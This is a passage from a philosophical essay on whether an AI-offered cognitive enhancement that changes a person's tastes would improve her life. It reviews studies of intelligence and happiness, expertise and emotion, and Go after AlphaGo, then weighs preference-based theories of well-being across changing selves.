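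Some losses would also remain after a successful reversal. The AI might restore Mara's old tastes exactly, and she might return to the pub after six years, eager to argue about the offside rule. But her friends would have spent those years without her. She could make new friends there or start again with the old ones, but if Cohen is right about existing value, neither would replace the friendship she had let go.

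## What studies find about intelligence, expertise and enjoyment

Whether the enhanced Mara would tire of her friends is partly a question of fact. Each of the three positions rests on factual assumptions, for instance that cleverer people enjoy different things, enjoy them more, or lose pleasures they used to have. Nobody has tested a programme like Mara's, but researchers have compared people who differ in intelligence, measured how schooling and training affect intelligence, and followed amateurs as they became experts. Go players have also spent a decade learning from machines that beat them.

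### Intelligence and reported happiness

Cleverer people seem to be slightly happier, if they are happier at all. In *The relationship between happiness and intelligent quotient*, Ali, Ambler and colleagues (2012) analysed data on 6,870 adults from a 2007 survey designed to represent people living in private households in England. Participants said whether, taking all things together, they were very happy, fairly happy or not too happy. They also read 50 words aloud, and the number of errors gave an estimate of verbal IQ. The very happy had an average IQ of 103.3, the fairly happy 102.1 and the not too happy 100.2. The three-point gap between the happiest and least happy groups is small compared with the sample's standard deviation of 17.

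Ali and colleagues also compared each band of ten IQ points with the top band, 120 to 129. In the table, a ratio above 1 means people in the lower band had higher odds of giving a less happy answer than people in the top band. The last column adjusts for income, marital status, health, neurotic symptoms, social life and the need for help with everyday tasks, as well as age, gender and ethnicity.

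| IQ band | No adjustment | Adjusted for income, age, gender and ethnicity | Adjusted for all these factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70–79 | 1.43 | 1.24 | 0.73 |
| 80–89 | 1.27 | 1.10 | 0.84 |
| 90–99 | 1.31 | 1.14 | 0.93 |
| 100–109 | 1.08 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| 110–119 | 1.06 | 1.03 | 0.95 |

In the top band, 43 per cent of people called themselves very happy. A ratio of 1.43 would put the lowest band at about 35 per cent. In the two bands from 100 to 119, the unadjusted ratios are so close to 1 that chance could explain the difference. If Mara starts with an IQ of 105, she has little reason, based on this survey, to expect that another twenty points would change her answer.

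After all the adjustments, people in the lowest band come out happier than people in the top one. This one result is weak evidence that intelligence itself makes people a little unhappy and that only its rewards make up for this. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.54 to 0.99, so it only just excludes no difference. Adjusting for neurotic symptoms, which include depression and anxiety, also removes part of what the happiness question is meant to measure. And people with very low scores who are nonetheless healthy, solvent and independent may be unusual in ways the survey missed.

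Ali and colleagues treat income, health and other factors as mediators, meaning steps by which intelligence might affect happiness. When they added each factor alone, needing help with tasks such as shopping or paperwork accounted for 63 per cent of the link between intelligence and happiness, and income for 58 per cent. These shares overlap, so they can't be added together. *Happiness and Cognitive Impairment Among Older Adults* reports a similar result from a smaller analysis. Higher cognitive scores went with slightly higher odds of being happy, but the link disappeared once the analysis included depression, disability, loneliness and contact with friends and neighbours.

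If intelligence works mainly through such things, an AI could help Mara more easily by doing her paperwork. *Three models for the regulation of polygenic scores in reproduction*, an ethics paper on genetic testing, makes the related policy argument that if intelligence improves lives only through social arrangements that could be changed, changing those arrangements would be an alternative to raising intelligence.

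Older studies mostly found no link between intelligence and happiness. *Does Intelligence Boost Happiness* (Veenhoven and Choi, 2012) reviewed 23 studies of 15,827 people in ten countries and found no correlation with IQ. The studies were too different to combine into one estimate, so the review describes their results separately. In four of six follow-up studies, people who had been more intelligent at the start were no happier later. A fifth found a benefit from verbal ability but not from mathematical ability. In the sixth, managers who had scored high in their twenties were less happy in their forties than colleagues who had scored lower. Another study followed exceptionally intelligent schoolchildren and found that forty years later, those with IQs above 180 were no happier than those with IQs above 140.

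The two papers' findings are compatible if the link is weak and concentrated among people with below-average scores. A difference as small as the one in England would be easy to miss in a modest sample, and Ali and colleagues suggest that small or selective samples may explain many of the earlier null results.

Veenhoven and Choi did find a strong correlation when they compared countries. Across 143 nations, average IQ and average happiness correlated at 0.60, where 1 is a perfect correlation. It fell to 0.35 after they adjusted for buying power, and among rich nations alone it was only 0.17. They conclude that people gain more from living among intelligent people than from being more intelligent than others. If true, this would be a reason to offer the programme to the whole pub, but the evidence for it is poor. The correlation depends on a cluster of mainly African countries that score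 low on both measures. The IQ figures come from Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen, whose national estimates other researchers have heavily criticized, especially those for Africa.

None of these studies measured what people enjoyed, but research on job satisfaction comes a little closer. The British Psychological Society describes a meta-analysis of 38 studies with nearly 30,000 participants. More intelligent people tended to have more complex and better-paid jobs and, through those jobs, more job satisfaction. But among people whose jobs were equally complex and well paid, the more intelligent were less satisfied. Boredom is the obvious explanation, though the correlation doesn't establish it. If boredom is the reason, people can outgrow an activity that used to suit them, as Mara may outgrow the offside rule. The same figures also suggest that finding something harder to do could help.

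### Raising ability and seeing what follows

Surveys compare different people, whereas Mara wants to know what would happen to her. Studies of schooling come closer to answering that, because extra schooling does seem to raise measured intelligence. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob's 2018 meta-analysis covered 142 estimates from more than 600,000 people, according to *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer’s disease*. The gain depended on the kind of study. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* reports gains of 5.23 IQ points for children who started school a year earlier, 2.06 for an extra year of basic education and 1.20 for a year of higher education. It challenges the last figure, because research on higher education relies on a weaker design and the true effect may be smaller or even zero.

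The better studies compare people whose schooling differed because of chance timing. Between 1955 and 1972, Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, with areas changing at different times in an essentially random order. Researchers could therefore compare young men from areas that had and hadn't changed, using the tests they all took on entering military service at 19. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* reports that they estimated a gain of 3.7 IQ points for each extra year of schooling. The paper also examines whether schooling improves general ability or only particular skills. The answer matters for Mara, because a pupil who has only become better at test questions may not hear a fugue any differently.

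The army's tests did not cover what the young men enjoyed doing in their free time. Even if they had, it would have been hard to isolate the effect of intelligence, because two more years at school bring new friends, books and job prospects as well as a few IQ points, and any of these could change what someone enjoys.

Training programmes are narrower, and researchers can assign people to them at random. In the online trial described in *Enhancing Cognitive Abilities with Comprehensive Training*, one group did varied mental exercises for ten weeks while another did crosswords. The exercise group improved more on tests of memory span, reasoning and arithmetic, and its overall score rose more than twice as much as the crossword group's. That score, the trial's primary measure, doesn't measure whether people whose memory span increased came to prefer different ways of spending their evenings.

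The trial by Jackson and colleagues (2012) is probably the closest to the one Mara needs. They reported that cognitive training made older adults more open to experience. Openness is a personality trait that includes curiosity and an interest in art and ideas, so an increase might well lead someone to choose a concert over the pub. But a person can become more curious and try more things without enjoying them more or changing her view of what makes an evening worthwhile. Trials that first raised people's ability and then measured both what they enjoyed and what they valued are hard to find.

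### Experts and their feelings

Becoming an expert resembles a moderate enhancement confined to one subject. It teaches people to notice things they used to miss, but Rocklage, Rucker and colleagues (2021) found in *Emotionally Numb* that people who gained expertise in something they did for pleasure went on to have less intense emotional responses to it. Their research covered more than 700,000 consumers and 6 million observations.

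The evidence is mostly about the words people use. Kellogg Insight's *Expertise Can Be a Buzzkill* (2021) describes researchers using a program that rates the emotional strength of words from 0 to 9, with "loved" at 8.26 and "enjoyable" at 6.58. In 13 years of film reviews, professional critics' reviews scored 0.126 points lower than ordinary viewers' reviews, after the researchers allowed for how favourable the reviews were. That difference is small, about a thirteenth of the gap between "loved" and "enjoyable".

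Critics may also avoid gushing for professional reasons. Tasting notes posted on wine and beer websites are better evidence because they let the researchers follow the same drinkers over time. With each additional wine or beer people reviewed, their notes became a little less emotional, whether or not they liked the drink. If training dulls delight and disgust equally, experts lose some pleasure but also some displeasure, so by a hedonist's measure they could end up better or worse off.

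Two experiments suggest how this happens. In the first, 601 people picked adjectives to describe photographs, took a short course on either photography or wine, and then described more photographs. People who took the photography course and said they had used it chose words about 0.1 points less emotional than before. Those who said they hadn't used it showed no decline, and neither did the wine group. Applying knowledge may therefore matter more than having it. However, although people were randomly assigned to a course, they chose whether to use what they learned, and those who did may have been less emotional viewers anyway.

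The second experiment, in which 196 people described ten photographs, is more encouraging. Those who rated themselves more expert used less emotional language, but this difference disappeared when the researchers had asked everyone to focus on their feelings. If this holds more widely, experts keep their capacity for feeling and can return to it. The enhanced Mara might still enjoy a simple tune if she stopped analysing it.

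Emotional words are also an imperfect measure of feeling, because experience changes how people write. Northeastern University describes research by Rocklage on nearly 3.7 million reviews of wine, beer and cosmetics, which found that reviewers start out confident, become hesitant and later regain their confidence. A drinker who begins to write "I think I taste cherries" may still enjoy the drink as much as before.

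Findings about wine, films and photographs may also not apply to fugues. A novice can enjoy a film straight away, so training can dull that enjoyment. Mara hears a fugue as clutter and will get little pleasure from it until she can separate the voices, so she has little enjoyment to lose. Training might therefore increase her enjoyment up to some level and reduce it after that. Bostrom's hard-working gifted musicians fit the first half of this suggestion, though their hard work is evidence of what they want rather than what they feel.

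### Go players and a stronger teacher

Professional Go is the closest example so far of a whole community learning from a superior AI. In March 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the great Korean players, by four games to one. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used a superhuman Go program to analyse more than 5.8 million moves professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They found that players' decisions became significantly better after such programs arrived. Moves that nobody had played before also became more common, and now tended to be good ones. Because the study compares periods rather than randomly chosen groups, Shin and colleagues only suggest that AI encouraged players to abandon traditional strategies and explore.

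A program's ratings may favor Go players who imitate programs. This bias matters less in Go than it might elsewhere, because the aim of the game is to win and the programs win. A player who adopts their moves can check whether she loses less often, but Mara has no comparable way to judge her evenings.

Better play hasn't brought more originality in every sense. According to Fanatical Futurist's *A decade after AlphaGo AI trained Go players are all thinking alike* (2026), professionals now train to reproduce the machine's moves as closely as they can, even when they don't understand them, and nobody can compete at that level without AI. Some people think this has drained the game of creativity, while others still see room for invention. Both findings can be right, because a move may be new in the history of Go and still be one that every rival has learned from the same program.

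Players' remarks about enjoyment are just as divided. In Asia Today's *알파고 10년, 바둑과 AI시대를 바꾼 시간*, the Korean professional Shin Jinseo says he found AI's way of playing only to win very creative, fascinating and fun. He used to prefer fighting and has tried to play more like the machine, but he warns against giving up one's own style to do so. He presumably always wanted to win, so his change of style looks more like learning a better means than acquiring a new value. His delight in the machine's moves is a new pleasure, however, and it came from learning more about a game he already knew extremely well. That counts a little against the idea that expertise always dulls feeling.

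Lee, by contrast, retired in 2019 largely because AI had changed what it meant to be a professional player, according to 연 (2026), *알파고로 흔들린 바둑인생... 결국 답은 나만의 생각과 실력*. In his memoir, he grants that AlphaGo found moves that convention would have kept humans from considering, but he thinks AI has been bad for Go overall, as Blue Roof Politics' *Lee Se-dol, Go Champion, Looks Back on Defeating AI* reports. In The Korea Herald's *Lee Se-dol returns to build with AI, not battle it*, he says that every human move contains the player's personality and emotions, which AI lacks, so the human game can continue.

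Lee seems to have kept his values and found that professional Go no longer met his standards as well. He could see that the new moves were stronger and still think the game had lost something. Similarly, Mara's evenings at the pub might get worse if everyone there had an AI in their ear that settled each argument about the offside rule, even though her own abilities and values would be the same as before.

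Company also affects enjoyment. A reader commenting on *How Go players disempower themselves to AI* complains that playing and reviewing games with an engine usually feels hollow compared with doing so with a person, partly because the engine can't talk about anything besides the game. On this view, an AI could improve a player's skill while making the game less enjoyable.

These are a few people's opinions, some of them given at public events. Shin Jinseo was speaking at an AlphaGo anniversary beside the head of Google DeepMind, and Lee made his remark at an AI company's demonstration. The journalist Jang Kang-myeong interviewed 30 current and former professionals for a book on AI and Go, according to the bookseller Librairie Coréenne. But later interviews can't measure how much the players enjoyed Go before 2016, and players who hated how the game had changed may have quit.

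### From these studies to Mara

More intelligent people differ from others in many ways besides intelligence. In the English survey, 15 per cent of people in the top IQ band had low incomes, compared with 60 per cent in the lowest. In the top band, 73 per cent were married or living with a partner, compared with 47 per cent in the lowest. Researchers can adjust for differences they have measured, but not for unmeasured ones, such as an encouraging parent or a lifelong habit of curiosity.

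Tastes may also affect ability. Nishita, Tange and colleagues (2019), in *Positive Effects of Openness on Cognitive Aging in Middle-Aged and Older Adults*, followed 2,214 people in Japan for about 13 years and concluded that openness helps people keep their mental abilities. Their study was observational, so it can't prove this. But if curiosity does help people stay sharp, improving someone's mental abilities wouldn't necessarily make her more curious.

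All the studies are also limited to the human range. The top band in the English survey ends at an IQ of 129, and Ali and colleagues note that their reading test tends to underestimate high scores. Even the children with IQs above 180 grew up to live ordinary human lives and had only human music to listen to. The results are therefore relevant to the moderate version of Mara's programme but provide almost no evidence about the radical one.

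Wanting something is different from enjoying it. The drinkers kept tasting as their notes became less enthusiastic, so they evidently still wanted the next bottle. They might have wanted it for the pleasure that remained, to complete a collection, or because tasting had become a weekend habit. Similarly, an AI that only observed the enhanced Mara's choices would be unable to tell whether she spent her evenings composing because she enjoyed it or for some other reason.

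### When the happiness scale changes

The AI might ask Mara how happy she is. Her answer would depend on how much she enjoyed her life and how she interpreted the numbers on the scale. The programme could change both. Ali and colleagues warn that a single question about happiness may be less valid for people with higher IQs.

Suppose Mara rates her evenings from 0, for no enjoyment, to 10, for the best evening she can imagine. Before the programme, a typical evening gives her 16 units of enjoyment and the best she can imagine would give her 20, so she answers 8. Afterwards, a typical evening gives her 21 units, but the best she can imagine would give her 30, so she answers 7. Her score has dropped by a point even though her enjoyment has risen by nearly a third.

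The opposite error is also possible. Suppose a typical evening after the programme gives her only 14 units. She also now thinks of her wildest evenings as childish and no longer counts them, so the best evening she has in mind would give her 16. She now answers 8.75. Her score has gone up although she enjoys her evenings less.

The same effect could hide a difference between people. If one person gets 14 units of enjoyment from a typical day and can imagine 20, while a cleverer one gets 17.5 and can imagine 25, both answer 7 out of 10. A survey of many such pairs would find no correlation between intelligence and happiness, even though the cleverer people enjoyed themselves 25 per cent more. Veenhoven and Choi consider whether intelligent people end up no happier because they expect more of life. High expectations might spoil people's enjoyment or only make them score it more strictly, and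 we can't tell which from the scores alone. The scores could also be the same if intelligence affected neither enjoyment nor how strictly people score it.

One remedy is to ask Mara afterwards to rate her old evenings on her new scale. Sixteen units out of 30 comes to 5.3, and the rise from 5.3 to 7 correctly shows that she enjoys herself more. But this relies on her memory. If she now remembers the football evenings as giving her only 10 units, she will rate them at 3.3, and the improvement will look more than twice as large as it is.

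Another remedy, which doesn't rely on memory, is to ask Mara to rate a written description of somebody else's evening before the programme and again after it. Suppose the evening described is worth 10 units. If she rated it 5 before and 3.3 after, a researcher could infer that her scale had stretched by half. Her 7 on the new scale would equal 10.5 on the old one, so her typical evenings would now be better than the best she could once imagine.

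This correction works only if Mara still reads the description the same way. She might rate it lower because such evenings now seem dull to her, even though her scale hasn't stretched. The correction would then turn a real fall from 8 to 7 into a false rise to 10.5. An enhancement that changes her tastes would make her read the description differently. So a trial that followed the same people before and after enhancement would avoid many of the problems with comparing different people, but it would be especially exposed to this one.

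Whether the fall from 8 to 7 is an error depends on what the question is supposed to measure. For a hedonist it is an error, because Mara has more pleasure than before. But if happiness means being satisfied with one's life by one's own standards, her answer may be accurate, because although she enjoys her evenings more, she is less satisfied with them now that she knows how much better they could be.

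## How preference-based theories count a life whose preferences change

A preference theorist asks whether Mara gets what she wants, and so doesn't need the happiness scale. But the programme would change what Mara wants, so "satisfy her preferences" could refer to the preferences she has now or the ones she would have afterwards. In *Prudence* (1980), Bricker points out that people's values change throughout their lives, so a person's idea of the good at one time may conflict radically with her idea of it at another. Better information wouldn't resolve the conflict, because the present Mara and the enhanced Mara could both know all the facts and still want to spend their evenings differently.

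Suppose Mara now wants football evenings with a strength of 8 and composing with a strength of 2. After the programme, she would want football with a strength of 2 and composing with a strength of 12. She will spend her evenings on football if she declines and on composing if she accepts. Assume for now that a unit of strength means the same before and after.

We could judge each life by the preferences Mara would hold while living it, or judge both lives by the preferences she holds today. We could also treat the preference she would abandon as a loss and subtract it. She may also wish today, say with strength 7, to grow musically, which the programme would satisfy.

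| Standard for judging the two lives | Declining | Accepting | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences she would hold in each life | 8 | 12 | Accept |
| Present preferences | 8 | 2 | Decline |
| Preferences she would hold in each life, minus the one she abandons | 8 | 12 − 8 = 4 | Decline |
| Present preferences, plus the wish to grow musically | 8 | 2 + 7 = 9 | Accept |

Every row counts only preferences that Mara has or would have, so a preference theorist can't reject any row for ignoring what Mara wants. The theorist needs some other reason to choose between the rows.

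### Judging a life by the preferences held in it

Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, defends the standard in the first row. In one of his examples, a philosopher must choose between teaching in Oxford and working as a folk fiddler in Sweden, and will prefer whichever life he leads. In another, someone will wish she were single if she marries, and married if she stays single.

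In *Prudence for changing selves* (2006), Bykvist compares how strongly the fiddler would favour his life as a fiddler with how strongly the philosopher would favour his life in Oxford. He treats how a person would have felt about a life had she never led it as irrelevant. On this view, the two 2s in Mara's case drop out, leaving the 8 and the 12. This avoids the problems that arise if the preferences a person actually ends up with decide which life is better. Composing would then be better for Mara if she accepts and football would be better if she declines, so she would have to know what she was going to choose before she could work out what to choose. The person thinking about marriage would be in a worse position, because whatever she did would be a mistake.

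Bykvist's main argument is about cases where the two selves rank the lives the same way. Suppose that without the programme Mara would be indifferent to her football evenings, at 0, and would mildly dislike composing, at minus 2. The programme makes her keener on everything, so that she rates composing at 6 and football at 8. She prefers football either way. But if she declines, she will lead a football life she is indifferent to, and if she accepts, she will lead a composing life she likes. He concludes that the composing life is better for her, even though both selves rank it second. This is a good reason not to let rankings alone decide which life is better, but a weaker reason to accept the programme in the original case, where Mara already likes her life a great deal.

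For simplicity, Bykvist also assumes that a person's attitudes stay the same throughout each life he compares. He says that his theory doesn't settle conflicts between preferences held at different times, or what to say about creating new preferences and satisfying them. Mara's decision involves both problems, because she has years of football evenings behind her and the programme would create most of the preference that it then satisfies.

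Sometimes a person's later preferences should clearly decide what they choose now. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) imagines ordering ice cream on a Monday for delivery on Friday. He likes lemon sorbet early in the week and dark chocolate at the end, so he should order the chocolate. He also describes his brother, who hated broccoli and refused to learn to like it because he would then end up eating it. The joke works because the brother would enjoy the broccoli once he liked it. But in both cases the person values the pleasure of eating throughout, and only the food that provides it changes.

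Pettigrew thinks the approach fails when values themselves change. He describes a novelist, Chinara, who longs to have written a book while she is writing it, but will stop caring about it once she has finished. She never has what she wants at the time she wants it, yet it seems perfectly reasonable for her to write the book. Bykvist can answer this objection because he asks what Chinara thinks of her life as a whole, and she might well favour a life spent working towards something. He has more trouble with Pettigrew's other objection, that the approach makes it too easy to justify changing one's values. It is hard to see how Mara values her friends if she would trade them for any new interest she was going to want slightly more. Her approval afterwards may also be uninformative, because the programme produces the later preference. Pettigrew discusses a similar problem in a paper on nudges,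 where people may approve of a nudge only because it changed their values.

### Counting blades of grass

Suppose the AI offers a different programme, which would make Mara want to count blades of grass as strongly as the other would make her want to compose. John Rawls made the grass-counter famous as an example of someone whose aim seems pointless. Mara's preference for counting grass is 0 now, but afterwards it would be 12, and she would have enough lawns to satisfy it.

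If each life is judged by the preferences held in it, the grass and composing programmes both score 12, and Mara should accept either. If the abandoned preference is subtracted, both score 4, and she should refuse either. Neither method distinguishes the programmes. Subtraction also stops protecting her once the AI makes the new desire more than twice as strong as the old one. At 17, for example, the score after subtracting 8 would be 9, and she should accept. Her present preferences do distinguish the programmes, because she has a slight interest in composing and none in grass. Her wish to grow musically does too, because counting grass would do nothing to satisfy it.

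Parfit makes a similar point with an imagined drug. He offers to inject you with an addictive substance that will make you wake every morning with a very strong desire for another injection. The desire isn't painful unless it goes unmet for an hour, the injections aren't pleasant, and he will supply you for life. Suppose your preference not to become an addict counts for 100 and each morning's injection satisfies a desire that counts for 5. If we simply add up satisfied desires, the injections outweigh your objection from the twenty-first day, which implies that Parfit has made you better off, and hardly anyone would accept that.

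Parfit's remedy was to count only global preferences, which are preferences about a whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. You may want an injection every morning and still prefer, looking at your life overall, not to be an addict. This solves the drug case, because the addict in Parfit's example keeps regretting the addiction. But the remedy fails for the grass programme if the AI is thorough, because the enhanced Mara could wake up wanting a life of counting grass and judge that life, as a whole, the best one for her. Bykvist's numbers already stand for attitudes to whole lives, so his theory has the same difficulty.

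The philosopher Richard Arneson imagined a case closer to Mara's. In it, he is married to Sam, committed to his family and friends, and devoted to philosophy and mountain biking. A pill would replace all these desires with desires for things like mindless work and television, and would leave him with more satisfied desires over his lifetime. If total satisfaction is what counts, he should take it. Rawls complained that people who accepted such bargains would be "bare persons", ready to give up any attachment or loyalty for greater overall satisfaction. For them, a new desire could fully make up for the loss of an old one if it was strong enough and they satisfied it.

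That description could fit someone who cared more about having her desires satisfied, whatever they were, than about her friends or her football. The grass programme would give her what she wanted. But that would be an unusual thing to want most, and Mara doesn't. Dale Dorsey's example of Faith, an Air Force pilot, shows that the problem arises even when the new desire is sensible. Faith has long wanted to be an astronaut and would pass the last tests, but she could instead take a pill that would make her prefer to keep flying aeroplanes. Either choice would satisfy her preference, and flying aeroplanes is a fine career, but Dorsey still thinks she owes it to herself to take the tests.

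It is sometimes right to replace a desire. People are usually right not to marry the first person they fall in love with, and parents are right to help their children find new interests. A preference theorist needs to explain why those changes are good without also endorsing the change in the grass example.

### Whether a new preference adds anything

One explanation is that satisfying a preference is good only if the person already has it or will have it whatever we do, so creating a preference and then satisfying it adds nothing. Some philosophers hold this view, extending to preferences the attitude Jan Narveson took to population when he said he was "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people."

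This view gives no weight to the part of Mara's desire to compose that the programme would create. Accepting the programme scores 2, for the slight interest she has today, and declining scores 8. Counting only her present preferences gives the same result, but this view also counts future desires that she will have whatever she decides, such as tomorrow's hunger.

The view handles Parfit's drug and the grass well, since all the new desires come from the injection or the programme. Its defenders usually add that a new desire counts against a choice if it will go unsatisfied. Mara would have a reason to refuse the programme if it left her longing for an orchestra she could never afford, but she would have no reason to accept it just because it would create that longing and satisfy it.

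However, the view seems to imply that helping a child to love the violin does the child no good. A defender can reply that the child already wants not to be bored and will want friends with shared interests, and the violin may help with both. She can also say that the child was already disposed to enjoy the violin, so the lessons uncover an attitude instead of creating one. These replies are reasonable for most children. They apply to the composing programme only if similar things are true of Mara, and she isn't bored or short of friends. If she has no hidden disposition to love composing, a defender has to say that 12 units of satisfied desire would do nothing for her, which is hard to believe of someone who has been composing happily for twenty years.

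A compromise is to count new preferences but require them to meet a higher threshold. For example, subtracting the abandoned preference means that the new desire must contribute more than 16 units, where a simple comparison requires more than 8. But any fixed threshold has the weakness already noted, that a strong enough desire to count grass would meet it.

The subtraction also needs a reason, because not every desire that disappears leaves something unsatisfied. Bykvist mentions that we want some things only on condition that we go on wanting them. Many people want to be married only if they will still want it when they are, but he wants to be honest in the future even if he stops caring about honesty. If Mara wants football evenings only for as long as she enjoys them, losing the desire leaves nothing unsatisfied, and accepting should score the full 12. If she wants to stand by her friends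 even if she one day finds them dull, the programme frustrates that desire, and subtracting it makes sense. Her 8 probably includes both kinds of desire. If 3 of it depended on her continued enjoyment and 5 didn't, accepting would score 7 (12 minus 5), and she should still narrowly decline.

### Wanting to want something else

Mara already wants to grow musically, so the programme can't have created that preference. Pettigrew gives the example of Giang, who values seriousness and disdains frivolity, but would like to be a little less like that. His friend Gail strikes about the right balance, and he expects to become more like her if he spends more time with her. It seems sensible for him to do so, even though it goes against his present tastes.

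The wish changes the result in Mara's case only because it is fairly strong. Accepting scores 2 plus the strength of the wish, so the wish has to be stronger than 6 to outweigh football. This sum may also count the same preference twice. If her slight interest in composing is part of her wish to grow musically, accepting should score only 7 and she should decline. The wish may also be more specific than the AI assumes, since someone who wants to grow musically by practising for years may not want to wake up with the ability.

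Some philosophers would let the wish overrule Mara's other preferences because it is a meta-preference. Pettigrew sees no good reason for that. If Mara loves the pub and wishes she loved music more, her preferences don't fit together, but she could fix that either by dropping the wish or by changing her tastes. He compares her to someone who believes that the temperature is below 15 degrees but denies that it is below 30. That person has to give up one of the two beliefs, but logic doesn't determine which.

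Meta-preferences can also change. The present Mara might want to be more musical, while the enhanced Mara might wish she could still enjoy a night at the pub. We would then need to know which Mara's meta-preferences count, which is the original problem again. The present Mara's wish to be more musical is still the best way so far to tell the two programmes apart. But it distinguishes them only because of what she happens to wish for, and a person who longed to be fascinated by grass would have the same reason to accept the other programme.

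### Giving every self some weight

Pettigrew's own proposal is to treat a person as a group. The present Mara makes the decision, but she makes it on behalf of all the Maras, past and future, and she should take a weighted average of what they want. If she declines, her later self will want what she wants now, so declining scores 8 whatever the weights. If she accepts, the present Mara gives composing 2 and the later Mara gives it 12. With a weight of *w* for the present Mara and 1 − *w* for the later one, accepting scores

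2*w* + 12(1 − *w*) = 12 − 10*w*.

This is more than 8 only if *w* is below 0.4. If the two Maras count equally, accepting scores 7, so she should decline. Pettigrew works through a similar case about Aneri, who is choosing between becoming a police officer and a conservation officer. She gives the police job 3 now but would give it 10 after some years in the job, and she gives conservation 5 throughout. She should join the police if her present self's weight is below five sevenths.

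The result therefore depends on the weights and the number of selves. Suppose each year of Mara's life counts as one self, all the selves count equally, and she has thirty years ahead of her. If we include only this year and the next thirty, accepting scores about 11.7. If we add the twenty years she has already spent loving football, the score falls to about 7.9, which is just low enough that she should decline.

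In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), a post on the blog Open for Debate, Pettigrew suggests that the present self may owe something to past selves who made sacrifices for her. If Mara once turned down a good job in another city to stay near her friends, then on this view she has some reason to consider what her younger self wanted. He also thinks she must give her future selves some weight, because her decision affects them, and may give her present self a bit more. He admits that this leaves "a lot of wiggle room", so both choices may be rational.

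That flexibility suits many real decisions, such as whether to have a child, where reasonable people choose differently. It suits the AI's offer of the grass programme less well. With a present preference of 0, accepting scores 12(1 − *w*), which is more than 8 whenever the present Mara's weight is below one third. Mara can avoid this result by giving her present self enough weight, but the averaging provides no reason to do that for grass and not for composing.

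### Whether 12 is really more than 8

All these sums require the enhanced Mara's 12 and the present Mara's 8 to be on the same scale. If they aren't, comparing them is like comparing a Fahrenheit temperature with a Celsius one. Pettigrew explains that two scales match only if they have the same unit and the same zero.

A simple way to match them is to give each Mara's worst imaginable outcome 0 and her best 1. But as with the happiness scale, if the enhanced Mara could imagine much better evenings, composing would score lower even though she wanted it just as much. Pettigrew raises a similar objection: if a man kept imagining worse tortures, everything else would move up his scale, including lemon ice cream that tasted no better than before.

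Another way is to look for a preference the programme doesn't affect. If both Maras prefer a hot bath to a cold one by the same amount, we have a common unit, but not a common zero. If we subtracted 5 from every score on the enhanced Mara's scale, she would still prefer a hot bath by the same amount and composing to football by 10 units, but composing would now score 7, and declining would win. The subtraction matters because the enhanced Mara will exist only if Mara accepts, so it lowers the score for accepting but not for declining. If she were going to exist whichever option Mara chose, it would lower both scores equally and wouldn't affect the choice.

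Bykvist has a natural candidate for the zero, because he defines favouring something as preferring it to something one is indifferent to. Both Maras could assign 0 to whatever they are indifferent to. Pettigrew might not accept this, since he denies that what is unimportant to one person must have the same value for her as what is unimportant to another has for him. Bykvist is less worried about measurement in general. People readily say that one person loves her partner more than another loves his, and he thinks such remarks make sense even if philosophers disagree about how to explain them. Some comparisons don't need a unit. If Mara would dislike her life without the programme and like her life with it, accepting is better by Bykvist's standard. But she would like both lives, so she needs a more exact comparison.

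Pettigrew suggests asking the later self to measure the change against differences she used to feel. Suppose the present Mara rates a cup-final evening at 11 and a wet Tuesday alone at 1. The enhanced Mara might say that composing has gone up for her by as much as she used to prefer the cup final to the wet Tuesday, which is 10 units and takes composing from 2 to 12. She might add that football has gone down by as much as she used to prefer it to composing, which is 6 units and takes football from 8 to 2. Two such judgements fix both the unit and the zero. Their accuracy depends on her memory of how much she used to want things, and the AI would have to predict them before Mara decided. L. A. Paul would doubt that Mara could check the prediction by imagining herself enhanced, since Paul thinks people can't do this reliably before a transformative experience.

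If the strengths of preferences held at different times can't be compared, we can't apply several of the standards, because we couldn't compare the 12 with the 8, subtract one from the other or average them. Mara could still go by her present preferences, with or without the wish to grow musically, because those numbers all belong to one person at one time. This is a practical advantage, but it doesn't show that her present preferences should decide the question.

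### Goods behind the preferences

Someone who thinks that composing is worth wanting and counting grass isn't may object to this arithmetic. The essay collection *Preferences* quotes two opposed remarks near the beginning. William James asks why any creature's demand, however slight, should not be satisfied for its own sake, unless another creature demands the opposite. Rawls says that, in matters of justice, the strength of a desire is no more a reason to satisfy it than the strength of a conviction is a reason to think it true. If James is right, the desire to count grass has a claim on us once Mara has it. But nobody is making that demand yet, so James's principle doesn't obviously require the AI to create the desire.

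In *The Amorality of Preference*, Jackson (2008) takes a position closer to Rawls's remark and applies it to what is good for a person. He argues that people prefer things because they value them on other grounds, and that preferring something doesn't make it valuable. The strength of a preference alone is therefore too little evidence of whether someone's life goes better. He supports enhancement but thinks its supporters are wrong to treat personal preference as beyond question. He regards some preferences, such as one for straight teeth, as mere matters of taste, but he thinks hearing is different because a deaf child would be missing the joys of music even if she never felt the lack. Many deaf people would dispute the example, but it shows how an objective-list theorist might argue for Mara's programme. The present Mara doesn't miss hearing what goes on in a fugue, but hearing it might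 still be good for her.

On this view, it no longer matters that Mara's desires to compose and to count grass are equally strong. Composing uses and develops her abilities and brings her closer to something beautiful, so her desire for it responds to something good. The AI could make her want to count grass just as strongly, but that wouldn't make counting grass worthwhile. A preference theorist will reply that this is too harsh on a grass-counter who loves her work and harms nobody. The composite view mentioned earlier, on which well-being requires both having good things and wanting them, gives preferences a role but still implies that counting grass adds little to the contented grass-counter's well-being.

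Pettigrew considers a stronger version, on which there is one correct set of values and a change in what someone wants is a change in her beliefs about those values. New parents sometimes talk this way when they say that holding their baby taught them the importance of family. The enhanced Mara's 12 would then be a new estimate of how valuable composing is, and the grass programme would give her a wildly mistaken estimate of how valuable counting grass is. Pettigrew rejects this version because it requires an extreme objectivism, on which there is a single correct answer to how much everything matters. An objective-list theorist can hold a weaker view, saying that counting grass is worth very little without claiming to know exactly how a trio compares with an old friendship.

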